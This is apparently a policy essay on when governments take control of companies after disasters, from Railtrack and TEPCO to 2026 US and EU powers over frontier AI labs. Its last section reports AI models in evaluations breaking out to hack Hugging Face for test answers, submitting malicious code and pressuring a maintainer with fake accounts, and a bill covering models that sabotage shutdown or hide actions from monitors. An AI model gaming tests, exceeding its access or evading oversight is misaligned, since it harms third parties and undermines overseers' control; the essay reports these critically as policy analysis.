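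GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony to Congress ten days after the September 11 attacks, reported that airport screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that officials carried past them in tests in 1978, and 20% in 1987. Later figures were secret, but screeners' performance was still getting worse. At the 19 largest airports, staff turnover averaged 126% a year. Screeners at one airport started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant there paid $7. A 1996 law had required the Federal Aviation Administration to certify screening companies, but the agency had still not issued the rule five years later.

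Congress took airport screening away from the airlines within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks. The Senate voted 100–0 to make the screeners federal employees. The House preferred a bill that also allowed contractors, but it too moved responsibility from the airlines to the government (Zwaniecki, *Congress Divided over Aviation Security*, 2001). One member noted in the Congressional Record that nobody in either party was proposing to keep the existing system. President Bush signed a compromise on 19 November 2001. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in all but five commercial airports.

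According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the hardest question in Congress was which arrangement would do more to reassure passengers. Supporters of a federal workforce doubted that anyone would trust the same contractors under new supervisors. Their idea was not new, which also helped. Before the attacks, GAO had asked airlines, airports, screening firms and outside experts about four ways to organise screening, two of them federal, and most respondents thought a federal service would do better.

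The airlines were also in financial trouble, which Congress dealt with separately. In September it gave them $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, but left them in private hands. The government took over airport security screening without taking over any of the companies.

Air travel recovered within a few years. Screeners checked about 2 million passengers a day before the attacks and about 2.5 million in 2024. The effect on safety is much less clear. In 2004 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security said that private and federal screeners performed "equally poorly" (The Washington Times, 2004). Roth (2015), a later inspector general, called the results of secret tests at eight airports "disappointing and troubling", and the airports with private screeners did no better or worse than the rest. No hijacker has seized an American airliner since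 2001, but stronger cockpit doors are probably a bigger reason for that than the switch to federal screeners.

### Railtrack after the Hatfield crash

Railtrack owned Britain's tracks, signals and stations. The government had sold it to private shareholders in 1996. On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under a train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died.

Railtrack did not know how many of its other rails had similar cracks. It had no register of the condition of its track, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). It had lost many of its engineers at privatisation, and it paid contractors a fixed price for maintenance without a clear idea of what work they did. So it slowed trains at nearly 2,000 places until someone could inspect the rails, according to Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*. Its managers may have been more cautious than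 the danger justified, partly because they feared prosecution if another train crashed.

This caution was expensive because Railtrack had to compensate the train companies for delays. Railway Gazette reported £561 million in extra penalty payments in the year to March 2001, more than one and a half times the previous year's profit. Railtrack also replaced 800 kilometres of rail, and it ended the year with a loss of £543 million. The cost of modernising the west coast main line was also rising, from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion, and would have done so even without the Hatfield crash.

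About two-thirds of Railtrack's revenue already came from public subsidy, so the company asked the government for more. Stephen Byers, the transport secretary, described the negotiations to the House of Commons (Hansard, 2001). In April 2001 the government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding. In July the chairman warned that without further help the company would be unable to declare itself a going concern in November. Railtrack wanted the government to cover all its costs, add a profit and suspend the regulatory system for four years. Byers refused to write a "blank cheque". On 7 October the High Court put the company into administration, and court-appointed managers ran it while a new owner was found.

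Eric Pickles, for the opposition, replied that Railtrack was bust "because the Government decided to make it so". He asked whether ministers had threatened the rail regulator with emergency legislation if he tried to help the company. Shareholders later sued, accusing Byers of engineering the insolvency, and lost. According to a summary of *Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another*, the judge held that a funder that pays only what it owes has not created an insolvency. That is surely right in law, but Pickles had a point, because the repairs and the west coast project left Railtrack dependent on the government, which then chose when to stop paying. Only that July, Byers had argued on television that nationalisation would paralyse the railway.

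The trains kept running throughout. The government set up a company without shareholders, Network Rail, which made the only bid for Railtrack. It paid £500 million for the shares and took on £6.3 billion of debt. A possible rival, Swiftrail, stayed out partly because Railtrack's records were poor and partly because ministers had said they wanted a non-profit owner. The government wanted Network Rail to count as a private business, although a public body carried its financial risk. Official statisticians reclassified it as part of the public sector only in 2014.

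Passengers used the railway more after the takeover, making about 80% more journeys in 2018–19 than in 2000–01. Punctuality was slower to recover. Before the Hatfield crash, 88% of trains arrived on time, but in 2003 only 80.5% did. The National Audit Office expected costs in 2008–09 to still be 30% above their level before the crash.

Safety improved, but not immediately. Seven people died at Potters Bar in May 2002, when Railtrack was in administration, and a passenger died at Grayrigg in 2007 after Network Rail's own staff missed an inspection. After that, no passenger died in a derailment or collision until August 2020. Network Rail had brought maintenance back in-house by 2005 (Network Rail, 2005), which probably helped. Automatic brakes and stronger carriages probably helped too, and they do not depend on who owns the track.

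### TEPCO after Fukushima

Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit for the damage from its reactors. The law had an exemption for exceptional natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it. Banks lent the company about ¥2 trillion within weeks of the accident, and in August 2011 parliament created a public fund to help it pay compensation.

TEPCO's *Notice Regarding Issuance of Preferred Shares by Third Party Allotment* (2012) explains why this was not enough. With its reactors off, the company had to buy much more oil and gas. Its net assets fell from ¥2.64 trillion before the earthquake to ¥0.53 trillion in March 2012, and its cash more than halved in a year. TEPCO warned that its debts might soon exceed its assets and that it was struggling to raise money for fuel and dismantling the wrecked reactors.

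The government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt. But the company supplied Tokyo with electricity, it was looking after the melted reactors, and the evacuees were relying on it for compensation. In bankruptcy, its bondholders would have been paid before the evacuees.

The Japanese government made control of TEPCO a condition of rescuing it. In February 2012 the industry minister, Yukio Edano, told TEPCO that he would not approve a plan for public capital unless the government got proportional voting rights, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2012). The fund paid ¥1 trillion on 31 July for 50.11% of the votes, as Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control* reported. That was enough to choose the board, and the fund could raise its share to 75.84% to push through reforms, according to The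 Japan Times' *Tepco to be nationalized on July 25 with 1 trillion transaction* (2012). Including earlier help, TEPCO's public funding came to about ¥3.5 trillion, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco gets government bail-out*.

Tokyo kept its electricity, but state ownership did little for TEPCO's nuclear plants. None of its reactors returned to commercial operation until April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). Some of the delay was the company's own fault. In 2021, the regulator banned TEPCO from loading fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after a series of security breaches there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. The regulator also rated the plant's security the worst of any operator's and kept the ban until December 2023, Newsday (2023) reported.

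One part of the Japanese state was restricting TEPCO while another part controlled it. Japan had made its nuclear regulator independent before TEPCO tried to restart any reactors, whereas Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had needed no licence after the Windscale fire. A government can control a company and still regulate it strictly if someone outside the company and its ministry can refuse permission.

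The state has now controlled TEPCO for fourteen years. *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026), a Jiji Press report of 4 December, says that the company may sell more than half of its non-nuclear business to outside firms and may give the government a "golden share" that would let it veto major decisions such as asset sales. TEPCO still needs about ¥500 billion a year to pay for the accident.

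### Disasters that left the company private

The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to which companies lose their independence. A year before Hatfield, a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, according to *Rail Privatisation*, a timeline by the campaign group Bring Back British Rail. The government didn't take over Railtrack or the train companies in response. After a collision at Southall killed seven people in 1997, the train operator paid a fine of £1.5 million. Even after Hatfield, a judge fined Balfour Beatty, the contractor that maintained the track, £10 million, and the firm stayed private.

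The Hatfield crash ruined Railtrack because the same fault could have been anywhere on the network, and the company had to slow trains across the country while it checked. It did not have to do this after the Ladbroke Grove crash, in which a driver had passed a red signal that was hard to see.

A company can also survive an enormous bill if it is rich enough. In April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and BP's well leaked for 87 days. The US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the agency that had regulated it. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion, but the company had made about $17 billion in profit in 2009 and had oilfields to sell. Drivers could also buy their petrol from other companies.

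During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, some people wanted the government to take over from BP and close the well itself. Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the response, asked what he was supposed to replace BP with. The government had neither the equipment nor the engineers to close a well a mile under the sea. Officials who wanted to take over from a frontier lab during an accident might face the same problem, since most of the people who understand the lab's models work there.

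### A state monopoly without an accident

The strongest form of state control in this history did not follow an accident. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", citing the common defence and security as a reason. It set up the Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. EBSCO attributes the commission to the need for a central authority and the wish to keep America's lead in nuclear research.

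Two physicists had died after radiation accidents at Los Alamos by the time President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but their deaths seem not to have influenced it. Congress acted because the technology was a weapon and the government already owned the plants that made it. Private firms such as General Electric ran some of those plants under contract. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954, once it wanted a civilian industry.

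A state takeover therefore doesn't require an accident, and a government that badly wanted a frontier model for its armed forces might not wait for one. But the 1946 law kept something that was already in public hands, which is easier than taking property from shareholders.

### What an AI accident would have to do

The hypothetical ambulance failure would probably not lead to a takeover, because the lab could settle with the families and the city could go back to its old dispatch software. For a government to take over the lab as Britain took over Railtrack, the accident would have to leave the lab unable to pay its bills while the public still could not do without its service.

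The lab's bills could grow much as Railtrack's did. Suppose hospitals, banks and water companies use the same model as the ambulance service. Suppose also that the lab knows training taught the agent to keep services online whatever the harm, but can't tell which other customers are in danger. It would have to withdraw the model everywhere, refund its customers and keep paying for the chips and data centres. Those costs could easily exceed the compensation for the original deaths.

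The size of the losses that would lead to a takeover depends on who owns or funds the lab. TEPCO lost about four-fifths of its net assets in little more than a year. An independent lab that relies on investors could fail much sooner if they stopped investing because of the accident. Google DeepMind belongs to a very profitable company and could probably pay, as BP did.

Insolvency alone would not force a government to step in. A court could sell the lab, and a large technology company might well buy it, unless the possible claims were so hard to estimate that nobody would make an offer. Customers could also switch to another lab's model, an option that users of Tokyo's electricity grid and Britain's railway tracks did not have. For a government to step in, dependence would have to be much deeper than in the ambulance case, with hospitals or payment systems built so closely around one lab's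 models that switching would take months. The government might then lend the lab money to keep the service running, but it would probably ask for control in return, as Edano did.

A bankrupt lab would still hold the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained system, and its creditors would want to sell them. This is another reason to intervene, one that did not exist with Railtrack. A government that thought a model dangerous might take custody of its weights even if no one needed the lab's service, much as Japan could not leave melted reactors to a bankrupt owner.

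Airport screening suggests an easier route, because the lab would not have to fail. A government could take over a single job, such as testing models before release or guarding their weights, and leave the rest of the company alone. The accident would have to frighten people away from something the economy needs, as the hijackings frightened them away from flying. It would also help if the labs already had a poor record at the job and officials had a plan ready. Taking over one job seems more likely than taking over a whole lab, and it could happen within weeks.

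A rescue would not necessarily speed up AI. Ministers who took over a lab to keep hospitals running would need its existing models, and might postpone the next one to save money. When Byers gave Railtrack's successor responsibility for operations, maintenance and renewals, Pickles complained that this meant the end of expansion. He was wrong about the railway, where passenger numbers rose sharply. A lab's progress on its next model would probably depend on whether the government also wanted that model for its own use, as the US government had wanted more bombs in 1946.

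## The powers governments already have over AI companies

Congress needed ten weeks to pass a law taking over airport screening, and Japan needed sixteen months to take control of TEPCO. The US government could act against a frontier lab much faster because it already has several laws it can use on AI companies. It used or threatened to use most of them in the first half of 2026, even though no accident had prompted it. Officials were worried about what the newest models could do and who would decide how the armed forces used them.

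### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing these two and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

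On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent because they treat Anthropic as both a security risk and an essential supplier.

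The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill government orders before all others when national defence requires it. Past governments have used it to build up aluminium production and, during COVID, to redirect medical supplies. It is probably the most direct route to state control of a lab, because the government can decide what the company supplies and to whom while leaving it in private hands.

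The Defense Production Act might not work if the government wants something the lab doesn't already make. Claude's two limits were in a contract, so the Pentagon could have demanded the same model on new terms. But a model can also refuse a task because of how the lab trained it, and then officials would have to order a different model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, points out that it is unclear whether the act can compel a company to make a new product, even one as well understood as a ventilator. Officials could hardly specify how a model's training should turn out. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide the question.

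Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Lawfare wrote that the government had apparently chosen "something more dramatic" than the Defense Production Act.

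The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written the memo that justified the designation and called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March, the day the formal letter reached the company, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older, section 3252 of the code on the armed forces, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal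 appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the 2018 law.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were all unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's entire case was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but nobody disputed in court that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have tried to force the company to supply them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

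The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of the armed forces in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to stop it working as the buyer wants. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions for ever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority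 also accepted that, when the matter was urgent, the Pentagon could exclude the company first and hear from it afterwards.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She seems right about at least the consequences. Every frontier lab shapes its models by training them, so on the majority's reading the defence secretary could designate any lab that refused a contract term he considered essential.

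A federal appeals court ruling allows the Pentagon, for now, to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). The Pentagon cannot order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

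The designation was a weak tool for restricting AI. It took away one customer but left Anthropic free to train and sell any model it liked. The government itself was still interested in Anthropic's models. In April, while both lawsuits were running, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it.

### The Fable 5 suspension

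On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a restricted-access version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

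The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the Fable order and that none needed to.

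Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique officials had described to it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every lab to this standard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter gave no specifics that an outsider could check against Anthropic's account.

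The government's legal position was uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that it isn't settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply chain designation. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about what they called a significant new application of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic complied, and the government backed down before any court ruled on its letter.

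On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to security commitments by the company. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke them. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

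Within eighteen days, this restriction had won officials a promise of influence over future releases, which is closer to state control. Officials who can shut off a company's best product can ask for a lot in exchange for restoring it.

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers after the government asked, but did not order, it to do so, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported the request. Such a request requires no statute or finding and leaves a court nothing to review. OpenAI was free to refuse, but at the time Anthropic's best public model was offline because of a government letter.

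### The June order and memorandum

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of action. It invites labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. PPC Land notes that the scheme closely resembles President Biden's mandatory testing rules, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, until the industry and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected.

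The White House said in its order that it was not creating a licence for AI models, but the Commerce Department then required one under an existing law. The order's promise limited only what officials could do under the order and did not affect their existing powers.

The review is a very mild restriction. It can delay a release by a month if the lab agrees to take part, but officials cannot block the release at the end. It does give the security agencies a role, however. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability, and officials help choose who gets early access. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, expects voluntary review to become normal and eventually compulsory, particularly if a model released without review later causes harm. That is plausible, because the staff and tests would already be in place, and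 after an accident the government would only have to make the review compulsory.

A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. It directs the security agencies to adopt AI faster and test it rigorously, and it bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens. It also allows the agencies to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with government policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets this provision as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. The memorandum governs what the government buys, so its effect on a lab depends on how much the lab wants government contracts.

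Klare calls the new approach "custodial" and attributes it partly to evidence that advanced models had got round their guardrails. He spends much longer on two other causes, the Anthropic dispute and Mythos's skill at finding flaws in software. The dates also suggest that these two mattered more. Hegseth told the Pentagon to demand "any lawful use" on 9 January, the designation came in March, and the order, memorandum and Fable letter came within eleven days in June. Anthropic did not report that its models had broken into real computer systems until 30 July. By then Washington had moved some way towards control because it wanted the models for its own use and feared what others might do with them.

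### Buying or seizing a lab

None of this made the government an owner. The nearest precedent for a public stake is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to convert $8.9 billion of government funding for the company into a stake of about 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders supported the idea because taxpayers would get something back. The stake came without a board seat, and the government promised to vote with the directors on most questions. A similar share of a frontier lab would give the public some of the profits but almost no say in what the lab built. Japan's stake in TEPCO, by contrast, gave it control of the company.

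A president could not seize an AI lab without authority from Congress. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed that authority. Congress could pass a law authorizing a seizure, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners a fair price, probably hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading lab.

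The price would be much lower after a financial collapse. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government forces a lab to retrain its model against the wishes of its staff. Senior researchers leave, investors become alarmed, and the lab can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts and asks for board seats in return. By then the customers have left, so the state has acquired a lab that is no longer among the best.

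Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives this theory little support so far. Semafor noted that Fable 5 was briefly the most powerful model widely available to consumers, less than four months after the president told agencies to abandon the company. But the Pentagon never made Anthropic retrain Claude, the step that starts the decline in jhallard's story. An accident could start the same decline and let the government get control cheaply, although the government might not want what was left.

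### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has a much clearer power to restrict. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier labs sell. It can demand documents from a lab. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects an EU-wide risk, it can test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the lab to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

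The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine, but no court has tested these powers, which are four months old. They are also slower than a letter from the Commerce Department, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear from the company before fining it. They apply to what labs sell in Europe, so the Commission could take a model off the European market while the lab went on training its successor in Texas.

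The US government could also block the Commission's access to a model. PPC Land, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that when the Commission sought access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, Anthropic replied that it needed the US government's permission. American officials opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments. The Commission announced an agreement on 1 June, after weeks of talks. It can now demand access by law, but another export-control letter could forbid a lab to provide it. An American lab facing both orders would probably obey Washington and risk the European fine.

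### Using these powers after an accident

The powers differ most in what officials have to prove before they can act.

| Power | Who can use it | What they must find | How fast it works | Have courts tested it on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president and officials he authorises | National defence needs the product | Hegseth gave three days' notice | No |
| Section 3252 designation | The defence secretary | An adversary may sabotage a security system, and nothing milder will do | Immediately | Yes, a judge struck it down |
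| 2018 supply chain law | The defence secretary, for military systems | Any person may manipulate a product the military relies on | Immediately, if urgent | Yes, upheld 2–1, with a rehearing request pending |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | The technology may reach dangerous foreign users | The same day | No |
| Informal request | Any senior official | Nothing | As soon as the lab agrees | There is nothing to test |
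| Pre-release review | The NSA decides which models are covered | The model has advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release | No, because it is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | Probably weeks or months | No |

If the ambulance failure happened in an American city next week, no federal law would give officials a general power to withdraw the AI model because it was unsafe. Anthropic has said that the government should have this power, with a transparent process based on technical facts. Without it, the fastest tool would be the export-control letter. Its legal purpose is to keep technology away from foreigners, which is unrelated to a domestic accident, but it would get the model switched off by that evening. The lab could sue, but it would probably negotiate instead, because suing would mean asking a judge to let the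 model back on while families were holding funerals.

None of these American powers clearly lets officials order a lab to stop training its next model. An export letter might slow the work, because foreign employees could not use the model without a licence, and a presidential order to put military work first could delay commercial projects. Stopping training would need a new law. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, but its airport screening law still took ten weeks. In that time, security agencies might already have agreed with the lab on who could use the model and when the lab could release another.

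## What governments did after AI agents broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026 an accident gave the US government a reason to use these powers, but it mostly did not use them. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped the test and broken into another company's servers. Over the next five months more cases came to light, members of Congress wrote several bills, and the White House persuaded six companies to sign a one-page set of promises. No government is known to have taken a model off the market because of these accidents.

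### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main public library of AI models, tools and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, an AI system attacked its servers, taking tens of thousands of separate actions without human direction. Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack came from its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its newest, and a more capable, unreleased prototype.

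OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking, so it switched off some of their safeguards and set them a series of exercises. The models guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers and attacked it to get them, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. This was a clear case of misalignment as well as an accident, because the models pursued a high score rather than the measurement OpenAI wanted.

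The damage was small, and nobody was hurt. The models took test answers from Hugging Face's main database, using stolen credentials along the way. They also got into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during separate tests. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration.

The time OpenAI took to notice is more worrying. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the models' escape at around 9 July and OpenAI's first evidence of it at 18 or 19 July. By then Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI's announcement says its own security team discovered the activity, which may be true, but it doesn't mention the delay of nine or ten days. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask which company noticed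 first and when OpenAI told Hugging Face.

Restricting AI models can also make it harder to defend against attacks. Hugging Face reported that the safeguards on the leading commercial models hindered its defence, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may also refuse to help someone who is being hacked. It used its own open-source models instead.

OpenAI switched off the prototype, encrypted it and kept its researchers away from it. It tightened the controls on its computer systems "at the cost of research velocity", and brought in outsiders, including METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to study how the models had behaved. This is the clearest example of the accident slowing AI work, and OpenAI imposed the slowdown on itself. Some people in the field thought the company was still withholding too much information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini,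 2026), Helen Toner, the head of a security research centre at Georgetown University, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

### More cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It was the second frontier lab in ten days to disclose this kind of incident, so officials could hardly blame the problem on one company's carelessness.

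The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, also had an accident. In July it ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the internet connected and the safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and concluded that no harm had resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

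This incident is a caution for people who want governments to run frontier AI themselves, because the model misbehaved at a state institute staffed by safety specialists. However, the institute told the public within three months, which is a much better record than that of most of the military programmes.

By late September, news of AI models hacking into government databases was increasingly common, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In October it emerged that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

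### What the labs had to report

OpenAI probably did not have to tell any government about the July attack. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires a lab to report on the models it uses internally, or on incidents involving them. Three states have reporting laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315), but Covino and colleagues think the attack fell below the thresholds in all three. Even when an incident meets the thresholds, the laws require little more than a summary.

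California set its reporting threshold at catastrophe, so the law is a poor way to learn that one is coming. The near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant hurt nobody, but a duty to report it to other plants might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

The voluntary review that President Trump set up in June might not have helped, because it covers models that a lab plans to release, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Covino and colleagues suggest extending the review to models that a lab has started using internally. That seems right, since a lab's most capable model will often be one it hasn't released.

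The public learned about the July attack because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it. If the attack had hit a company with weaker security or more reason to keep quiet, OpenAI alone might have decided whether to tell anyone.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government order an AI model shut down. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the bill was introduced days after a model had gone rogue, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that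 the incident prompted it.

The accident gave Lieu and Moran a good argument for a bill they had already written. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites both the accident and the suspension of Fable 5 in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to get the model switched off.

The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to any company that sells access to such a system and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop the model running and shut it down altogether.

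The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after deciding, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
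- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the people or software monitoring it.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The company would have 15 days to report such an incident. If it received an order, it could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A month of defiance could cost up to about $600 million, more than the yearly revenue that brings a company under the act.

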